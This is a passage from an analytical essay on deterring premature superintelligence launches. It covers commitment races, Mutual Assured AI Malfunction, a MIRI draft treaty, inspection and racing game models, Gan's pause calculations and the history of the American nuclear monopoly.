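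Other participants proposed ways out. One observed that a commitment has no effect on someone who hasn't seen it, so a driver in a game of chicken can wear a blindfold to defeat an opponent who throws away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on what the driver already believes, and may also end in a crash. Another participant suggested commitments with exceptions for unforeseen circumstances. Kokotajlo thought this would help, but somebody has to think of the exceptions, and an agent that learns about a determined bully while it is still thinking may write in an exception for the bully, which amounts to giving in.

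Despite all this, Kokotajlo said he was fairly optimistic. An agent that expects to meet many others that resist bullying has good reason not to bully them. He also suggested that an AI could begin with a modest commitment not to study what its opponents might do until it had settled on a good way of bargaining.

States are less exposed to this problem than his AIs because they commit slowly and mostly in public. A rival can watch a sanctions bill go through a parliament for months and respond before it becomes law. The danger grows if governments hand these decisions to automated systems or bind themselves in secret. Suppose two powers each adopt their own safety test. Each binds itself to punish any launch that fails its test and to retaliate against anyone who punishes a launch that passes. If one power launches a system that passes its own test but fails the other's, the other must punish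 the launch and the first must retaliate, although neither has broken its own rules. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a test before either bound itself to punish failures.

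## Stopping a launch before it is complete

The punishments discussed so far come after a launch, and they cannot be imposed on a launcher that already has a decisive advantage. The alternative is to act earlier, while the rival's system is unfinished and others can still stop it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. If a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Every state expects this response, so none should dare to try.

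### What MAIM assumes

The theory starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including its own allies. Promises to use the system peacefully are unlikely to help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take any comfort from such a promise by the United States.

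The state must also be able to interfere, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to damage. The projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

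From least to most severe, the possible measures are espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state that starts with the milder measures runs less risk of war and gives its rival a chance to stop.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that frightened states will sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone plans for it. The recommendation is that governments should make this situation more stable by discussing in advance which projects they consider threatening, explaining how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and not hardening their projects against sabotage.

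*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Seeing enough may be difficult, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.

### Mostly denial, with some punishment

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, unlike MAD, which threatens retaliation. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, and a saboteur doesn't need a treaty or a machine to make it carry out its threat.

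But denial alone may not persuade a rival to stop. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute a similar objection to David Abecassis of MIRI.

The threat of sabotage can deter a state from starting a project but fail to deter it from finishing one. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to a state, the project costs 20, and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of ending it. Before the state has spent anything, it expects a net loss of 10 points (a 10 percent chance of 100, minus the 20 it would spend), so it does better not to start. Once it has spent the 20 points, it expects to gain 10 by carrying on and nothing by halting, so it carries on.

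To make the state halt at that late stage, sabotage would also have to destroy something that halting would save. In this example, that thing would have to be worth more than about 11 points, since 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10. The data centre might be worth that much, because a state that halts can still use its chips for ordinary AI services. Losing the data centre and the danger that a conflict over the project will spread are the main elements of punishment in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state determined to go on would have to pay for defences even if nobody attacked it.

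MAIM's threat applies to safe launches as well as unsafe ones. A state that waited until its system was completely safe would still be on its way to dominance, so its rivals would have almost as much reason to sabotage it. The threat therefore does little, by Myerson's measure, to make the state wait for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly avoids this problem by tying the threat to what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage could choose a slower method that kept people in charge.

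### How much time sabotage buys

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the proposal to offer delays of at least several months. He isn't confident it would deliver even that, and he doubts that a few months would achieve much.

If the fear is that one state will dominate the others, delaying its AI developers by a few months could be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Sabotage that set American developers back by six months might then erase their lead without ending their work.

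The same delay does much less to prevent a catastrophe. It leaves the saboteur level with its rival or slightly ahead, perhaps with an equally unsafe system. If the saboteur keeps racing, it may make the dangerous launch itself, almost as soon as its rival would have. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China attacked American projects while continuing to race. But he also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

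Saboteurs could strike repeatedly, but their targets would become harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that MAIM can slow AI but not stop it for good, because algorithms and chips improve without anyone running a giant data centre. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, even if chips did not improve.

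Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify. That is a reasonable aim, but MAIM's value then depends largely on what states do in those years.

### Hardened and scattered projects

A state that expects sabotage will try to protect itself. It could move its computers underground, spread the work over many sites, or improve its defences against spies and hackers. Mowshowitz thinks human saboteurs will become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that AI systems could also find and repair weaknesses in a project's software.

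If the milder, quieter measures stopped working, a state would have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable.

The RAND critics doubt that even missiles would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But Delaney describes AI computing as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. The two claims are compatible if they concern different goals. Damaging a few sites might interrupt a single training run, but a country with spare data centres could start again elsewhere, and stopping it permanently would mean attacking many more sites.

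Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and reveals a state's intentions. If a state fortified its project while refusing inspections and ignoring milder sabotage, its rivals would know that it was making a bid for dominance. Delaney adds that sabotage can be useful without destroying a project, because a government that suspected tampering with its AI might not dare to use it for military work.

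A state could have innocent reasons to tighten security around an AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends strict security for the files that contain advanced AI models, to keep them away from terrorists and other dangerous groups. These defences will also keep out some saboteurs. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still monitor each other's projects and interfere with them without using missiles. A company would then have to leave its most valuable property partly exposed to foreign intelligence services, and risk other intruders getting in too.

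Researchers at RAND recommend the opposite. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that no one could gain by attacking it, and that both powers promise not to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

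Which advice is better depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single advance would let one state dominate the rest. If that is right, states have little to gain from sabotage and a lot to lose. If a sudden leap is possible, other states would have no way short of war to stop a well-protected project from launching.

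### From sabotage to war

Mowshowitz doubts that a conflict over AI could stay limited, and thinks missile strikes on many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state might wrongly believe its rival was secretly training a far more advanced system, and fire on the data centre to keep its threat credible. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

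Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A frightened state with poor intelligence might attack anyway. They argue that an agreed ladder makes this less likely, because each side can recognise a limited attack as a warning and respond before the next one.

This reply is only partly convincing, because an announced policy can also push a state into an attack it would otherwise have decided against. A government that had publicly promised to sabotage any intelligence recursion would lose reputation by backing down, even if its evidence was weak.

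The ladder also works as a warning only if the rival knows who is responsible. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states could not attribute attacks as reliably as they can under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attribution is unnecessary, since a project is just as broken if nobody knows who broke it. That is true if the aim is only to stop the project, but the rival cannot learn from an anonymous fault in a data centre what it should stop doing or whom to negotiate with. It might also blame the wrong country, which could spread the conflict.

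Delaney has estimated how likely the whole chain of events is, using the case in which the United States leads and China interferes.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Some reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it, and its leaders may find such predictions too speculative |
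| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up, and has no obvious moment to act |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Its projects might survive in protected sites, and hawks might see restraint as weakness |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold and the United States backs down. There is also about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks cause a serious delay but the United States doesn't back down. It might then retaliate or continue its work in better-protected places.

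Delaney counts his second premise as true only if attacks actually cause the delay, so the 25 percent does not estimate how often the threat would deter. If the United States decided not to race because it expected sabotage, China would never need to attack, and the premise would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney recognises this possibility, noting that the best American strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

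### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, under which second-strike capability meant that neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on constant readiness to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with MAD mainly a teaching aid, and say that their argument rests on specific features of AI. They are right that sabotage doesn't require a secure second-strike force. But MAD was stable because each side could safely wait, whereas MAIM may give both sides reason to hurry. The developer's project is vulnerable until it succeeds, and Mazarr points out that the developer may then be able to prevent any further attack. So the saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, and the developer has to try to finish before anyone notices.

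Whether rivals can stop a launch in time depends heavily on how fast the last stage is. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier trigger for responding if the recursion turned out to be shorter.

Everyone also understood what nuclear weapons did, whereas Mowshowitz argues that MAIM requires something close to common knowledge about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A state must believe that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously, that this power will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. A state that doubts any of these may go ahead. Mowshowitz notes that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme.

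Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will see the danger in time. Spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them is already part of the job of intelligence and cyber agencies. Accepted ideas about strategy can also change quickly, as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Mazarr, writing after their reply, saw little sign that ideas were changing. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

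### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

Even a risky and temporary threat might be better than the alternative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare it with racing to AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because a race makes wars and loss of control more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may fail to dominate the others. For example, competitors could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, or it could lose control of its own AI.

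If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 points whether it races or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but because the two options are tied, even a small additional chance of sabotage would make holding back the better choice.

It is harder to justify holding back when a rival is already racing, because a country still gets 1 point by racing too and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that a country that holds back can still use deterrence or offer cooperation to slow its rival down. This is the most important part of their argument for a government that believes it must either race or surrender.

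Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim that deterrence is safer than racing, because either could lead to nuclear war and they can't determine which is more likely to. The effect of deterrence on AI safety is also uncertain. Slower development would leave more time for research, but states in a hostile standoff might also train AI systems to seek power over their adversaries, and such systems could be harder to control. They think deterrence would deserve most attention if a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, seemed imminent while states had few other defences. They consider international cooperation essential in any case.

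### When a coalition makes the threat

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that combines cooperation with a threat of force. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban the largest AI training runs, track advanced chips and monitor how data centres use them. The restrictions would last until several conditions were met, including that safety researchers had a long record of solving the relevant problems.

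A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The draft would allow them against any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence or was about to start. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and states must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies.

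The measures are much the same as MAIM's, but the treaty attaches clearer conditions to them. A state that attacks must publish its reasons, name the activities and assets it is targeting, and say what would make it stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. By Myerson's standard, these limits strengthen the threat, because a state that complies has more reason to expect others to leave it alone. Members may also keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, which gives them something to lose.

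The draft addresses the objection that sabotage only delays a launch. It restricts large training runs and also research into better algorithms and more efficient chips, which should stop dangerous projects from getting ever smaller and easier to hide. To enforce the limits on research, governments would have to monitor and interview AI researchers, and the leading companies alone employ around 5,000 of them by the draft's estimate. Each country would also punish its own citizens for forbidden research. Unlike sabotage, this is deterrence by punishment, and it threatens the people whose work a secret project would need.

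Treaty members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate against it. This should make escalation less likely if the target is a small state outside the treaty, because that state could not count on a major power to defend it. The agreement would help less if the target were a major power. A government that had secretly broken the treaty to win the race would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

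The draft also allows members to attack a violator but does not oblige them to, so each might wait for another to take the risk. The United States and China would probably have to act first, because they have the most power and their own verification programmes.

The treaty is weakest if one of those two violates it. They would be the Council's first members, and short-notice inspections require the Council's consensus, so either could block such an inspection of its own sites. The other could still act alone, because the draft doesn't require the Council's prior approval. It would then be threatening a nuclear power with sabotage, much as under MAIM, though it would probably have better evidence from months or years of monitoring.

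## Seeing a launch in time and drawing the line

The treaty MIRI's researchers drafted lets members attack a project if there is credible evidence that someone is about to build superintelligence. Any threat against a premature launch needs a condition like this, because the rival has to know which act will be punished and the punisher has to detect that act in time to respond.

### What counts as a launch

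A developer trains a powerful system, uses it internally, perhaps lets it run AI research, and may eventually release it to the public. A punisher could draw the line at any of these points.

Public release is the easiest stage to see, but it comes last, and a developer who wanted power more than customers might never release anything. Training comes earlier and needs a lot of chips and electricity. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows from the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, which builds up month by month. In the paper's illustrative calibration, each contributes half of the total risk, so a line that covered only training would leave out half.

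In the same calibration, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months. A punisher that learned of the project three months late could miss most of that risk.

MAIM's line is the intelligence recursion, which is close to what people fear. But human involvement in AI research can shrink gradually, and a company whose engineers still approve its AI's work hasn't obviously crossed the line. From outside, a data centre doing automated research may also look much like one serving customers.

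A limit on computing power is easier to apply because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. It would catch very large training runs, including harmless ones, but miss a dangerous system that a developer had trained with less computing power by using better algorithms. Inspectors would also learn little from it about how a developer uses a model it already has. The limit would have to fall each year as algorithms improve.

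A safety certificate is closer to the real concern. A rule against using a system without one could cover internal use as well as public release, but inspectors would have to know that the system existed. A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. In the scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Those figures are judgments rather than measurements, but they imply that a certified launch could still be very dangerous.

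It may be easier to punish secret training than dangerous training. Under the group's Plan A, a proposed pause between the United States and China, each side would declare its computing power and train models only in data centres that inspectors audit. Training anywhere else would break the agreement, whatever its purpose. Two governments that disagree about whether a model is safe could still agree on whether it was trained in an audited data centre.

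### What outsiders can see

AI Frontiers objects that MAIM relies too heavily on observing computing power, chips and data centres, since progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. If DeepSeek had not published the model, they might have learned of it even later.

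The same indicators can also cause a false alarm. In an example from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

China may be able to monitor American AI companies more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, often at several sites and with poor security. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models openly. China might therefore detect an American launch in time to punish it, while the United States might miss a Chinese one.

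Monitoring can also make the race worse. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresaw part of this problem and want states to develop ways of telling threatening projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less hardware. A reply in AI Frontiers says that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

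Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an earlier trigger, which would give states more time to respond but would also mean that more harmless projects cross the line. The objection is weaker where inspectors work with the host's consent and only have to look for undeclared sites, though even they could easily miss a new algorithm.

### Missed launches and false alarms

By Myerson's measure, a missed launch and a false alarm weaken deterrence equally. In the three-move game, an unpunished launch gives the rival 2 points, and punishment takes away 5. A rival that waits gets 0, or −5 if it is wrongly punished. Waiting is better for the rival if a launch raises the chance of punishment by more than 40 percentage points.

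The punisher can choose how much evidence to demand before it acts. The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Evidence required | Launches punished | Innocent rivals punished | Rival's payoff from launching | Rival's payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 2% | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | −2 | −1 |
| Weak | 95% | 60% | −2.75 | −3 |

A punisher that acts on weak evidence catches almost every launch, but the rival launches anyway because waiting does so little to protect it from punishment. Requiring moderate evidence deters best here, although it means punishing one in five innocent rivals.

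Alarms are also less reliable when launches are rare. Suppose that 5 out of 100 rivals launch and the punisher requires moderate evidence. It will receive 4 true alarms and 19 false ones. If the threat worked perfectly, every alarm would be false. A punisher that understood this would hesitate to act on an alarm, and a rival that expected it to hesitate might launch.

A second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would reduce mistaken punishment. If the punisher acted only when both checks raised an alarm, it would punish 64 percent of launches and 4 percent of innocent rivals. The gap between the two rates would still be 60 points, so the threat would deter as well as before while harming a fifth as many innocent rivals. But a second check takes time, which a fast launch may not allow.

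### Announcing inspections in advance

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s in connection with arms control. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys this work, which includes cases where the inspector announces a strategy first and is bound by it. This commitment can deter a rival better, even without more inspections.

A small example based on *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows why. The punisher can inspect in only one of two months, and an inspection always catches a launch made that month. The rival gains 2 from an unseen launch and loses 3 if caught. The punisher loses 2 from an unseen launch and 1 from a launch it catches. Both get 0 if there is no launch.

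If the punisher uses its inspection in the first month, the rival can safely launch in the second. If the punisher saves the inspection, the rival knows it will come in the second month and won't launch then. So only the first month is uncertain, and each side has to act then without knowing what the other will do.

Without an announcement, the punisher inspects in the first month with probability 2/7, or about 29 percent, and the rival launches in that month with probability 2/3. The punisher loses 1.33 points on average. The punisher can't count on the rival to comply, because if it did, it would save its inspection for later, and the rival could then launch safely.

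Now suppose the punisher announces the same 29 percent chance of inspecting and uses a random draw that the rival can check to decide whether to inspect. The rival expects 0.57 points whether it launches in the first month or waits, so a very slightly higher chance of inspection makes waiting better. The punisher's average loss falls to about 0.57. Since it inspects about as often as before, almost all of its gain comes from making its behaviour predictable.

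von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove a more general result. A player who can commit to such odds in advance does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time.

The draw must be binding, however, because once the punisher expects the rival to comply in the first month, it would rather save the inspection. Even with a binding draw, the rival in the example launches in the second month if the punisher has already used its inspection. In von Stengel's longer games, too, the inspected party complies while inspections remain and breaks the rules once they run out. A punisher should therefore avoid a fixed budget of inspections that its rival can count.

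The inspector's advantage also depends on whether the other side has promised to comply. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) assumes that the inspected party has already done so and therefore can't openly threaten to cheat. This is true of a treaty member, but a rival outside the treaty has made no such promise and could announce first that it will launch, which would start the kind of commitment race that Kokotajlo describes.

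AI projects may break another of the model's conditions. Von Stengel allows for a series of violations in which the last is worth the most, such as the theft that gives a state enough nuclear material for a bomb. An inspector who can't tell how many violations have already succeeded can use the same odds of inspecting throughout only if the penalty rises in proportion to the violator's gain. If the last step of an AI project brings a decisive advantage, the violator's gain jumps at that step, and the penalty can no longer be imposed.

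These models assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announced inspections still lead the inspected party to comply. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. A rival that intends to comply therefore has its own reason to help inspectors get accurate information.

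### When a developer can't tell whether its rival has stopped

Monitoring also matters to developers who would like to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. No outsider punishes either firm.

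If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival's technology would stay frozen while its own improved. That belief makes continuing look as attractive as possible. Once even a firm with that belief would stop, a real firm can stop safely, because its rival will see it stop and want to stop too.

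In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a proportional rate of 0.8 by advancing, and 0.5 of that comes from taking the rival's share. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises with the technology level. The firms stop by the time the disaster rate reaches 0.8, at a technology level of about 3.5. A monopolist would stop at a level of about 1.9.

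Now suppose that a firm detects its rival's stop after an average lag of 1/ω. A firm that stops first falls further behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. If the lag is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though the firms might also reach one in which they do stop.

The lag may have to be very long. In another example, if the unit of time is a year, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Ending the danger is worth so much to the firms that even a one-in-16 chance of the news arriving before the disaster can justify stopping first.

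With faster news the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the news is fast enough, this waiting carries the race past the upper limit by an expected amount of order 1/ω, so the overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. In the same example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula bounds the expected overshoot at 5.6 months when news takes about a week and 2.2 months when it takes half as long. The true overshoot could be much smaller.

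The firms may also fear that their rival is irrational and will never stop. What happens then depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational. If news takes two years on average in this example, there are three regions:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, the firms might both stop immediately or race forever.
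- Above about 17 percent, two rational firms will probably stop. At 50 percent, the chance that they race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

Faster monitoring can make cooperation harder when trust is low. If trust is about 8 percent, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes two and a half years to arrive. When it takes one year, they can't, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again.

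An outside punisher could improve these results by penalising a firm that kept racing, but it would need evidence that the firm had done so. The firms themselves need proof that their rival has stopped. In the model, this proof is conclusive when it arrives. In practice, a developer would have to show that it had no hidden project, which may be harder than showing that another developer has one.

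### A pause leaves less and less time to respond

Stopping is permanent in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but countries that agreed to pause would keep their chips and could secretly start again. Gan calculates how much time the other side would have to respond.

In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, this help fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months and their research capacity doubles every year. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, even though its visible advantage stays the same. A follower that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years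 catches up in 5.7 months.

Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race openly. If monitors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1. Let m be the rate at which monitors find a secret programme, per month, and w the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

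3.2e^(−mw) + 1 − e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m points, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 points it gains from the pause. That limits m to about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9, and after that the loss from the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the gain from the agreement.

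The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit comes in month 10.9. If the two countries had equal computing power, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

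The minimum level of monitoring needed to deter a country with these payoffs would find only 32 percent of secret programmes in time. A country that valued victory more might still cheat, and would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for.

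The only punishment in Gan's model is a return to the race, which also hurts the country that imposes it. If an outside party could take one more point from the cheater alone, the minimum response time would fall from 6.9 to 4.4 months, and the agreement could last until about month 30. Like Gan's model, this assumes that monitors never make false accusations.

The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first, in month 39.6, to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone matters, the cheating would not be decisive, and the leader would have less to fear from it.

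The leader must also be willing to restart. The payoffs above assume less danger than the scenario they accompany. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then last only until month 10.4.

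## What the American nuclear monopoly and later strikes show

The leader in Gan's model would sometimes rather let a rival cheat than punish it by resuming the race. The United States faced a similar choice between 1945 and 1949. It had won the race to build the atomic bomb and expected the Soviet Union to build the next one. It could have publicly threatened to attack any country that tried, but it did not, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

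### Baruch's offer

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an international authority would own every dangerous stage, from uranium mining to enrichment, and license the harmless ones. A country that ran its own enrichment plant would be in violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess its intentions. The audited data centres in Plan A use the same idea.

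In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He left its severity for the nations to decide, but insisted that no great power could veto it. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised this clause as "unrealistic".

Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have had no protection if the others accused it unfairly. It would also have had to give up its programme first, since the United States promised to destroy its own bombs only once the authority could stop anyone else from building one. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. In a telegram, Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, quoted his demand for a ban on the weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. Judging by the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for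 International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but doubted that agreement was possible or even desirable.

The commission approved the plan on the last day of 1946, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, Soviet opposition in the Security Council ended it. Myerson argues that certain punishment deters a country only if restraint would make it safer, and the Soviet Union had only an American promise that it would.

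### The ultimatum nobody sent

Some people wanted a blunter threat. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued early in 1946 that the United States should destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that capacity had developed far. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept international control of atomic weapons. He expected the Soviets to give way, though he later said that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to have the bluff called.

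Quester, in *Nuclear monopoly*, sets out the strategic case for preventive war, which means starting a war now to avoid a worse one later. A war in the late 1940s, with a few primitive bombs on one side, might have prevented one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. Quester objects that theories of nuclear deterrence skip over this choice by assuming that assured destruction has to be mutual and that the United States would "of course" never have struck first.

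Gentile describes the idea of preventive war as widespread after 1945, although leaders were cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. No administration adopted it, and morality was only one of the obstacles.

According to declassified figures, the United States had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, as the historian David Holloway recounts, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. For most of the monopoly, the United States had fewer than seventy bombs. The Soviet army could also have occupied much of Western Europe in response. The monopoly did not make Soviet leaders especially timid either, since they blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

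Americans also did not know how long they had. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts expected the monopoly to last four or five years, but Groves and Vannevar Bush, a senior overseer of wartime research, expected about twenty. Bush had been closer to the truth during the war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that he and James Conant then expected the lead to last three or four years at most. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The United States set up a system to detect a Soviet explosion, according to American Scientist's review of Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn*, and it worked, but it could reveal a bomb only after the Soviets already had one.

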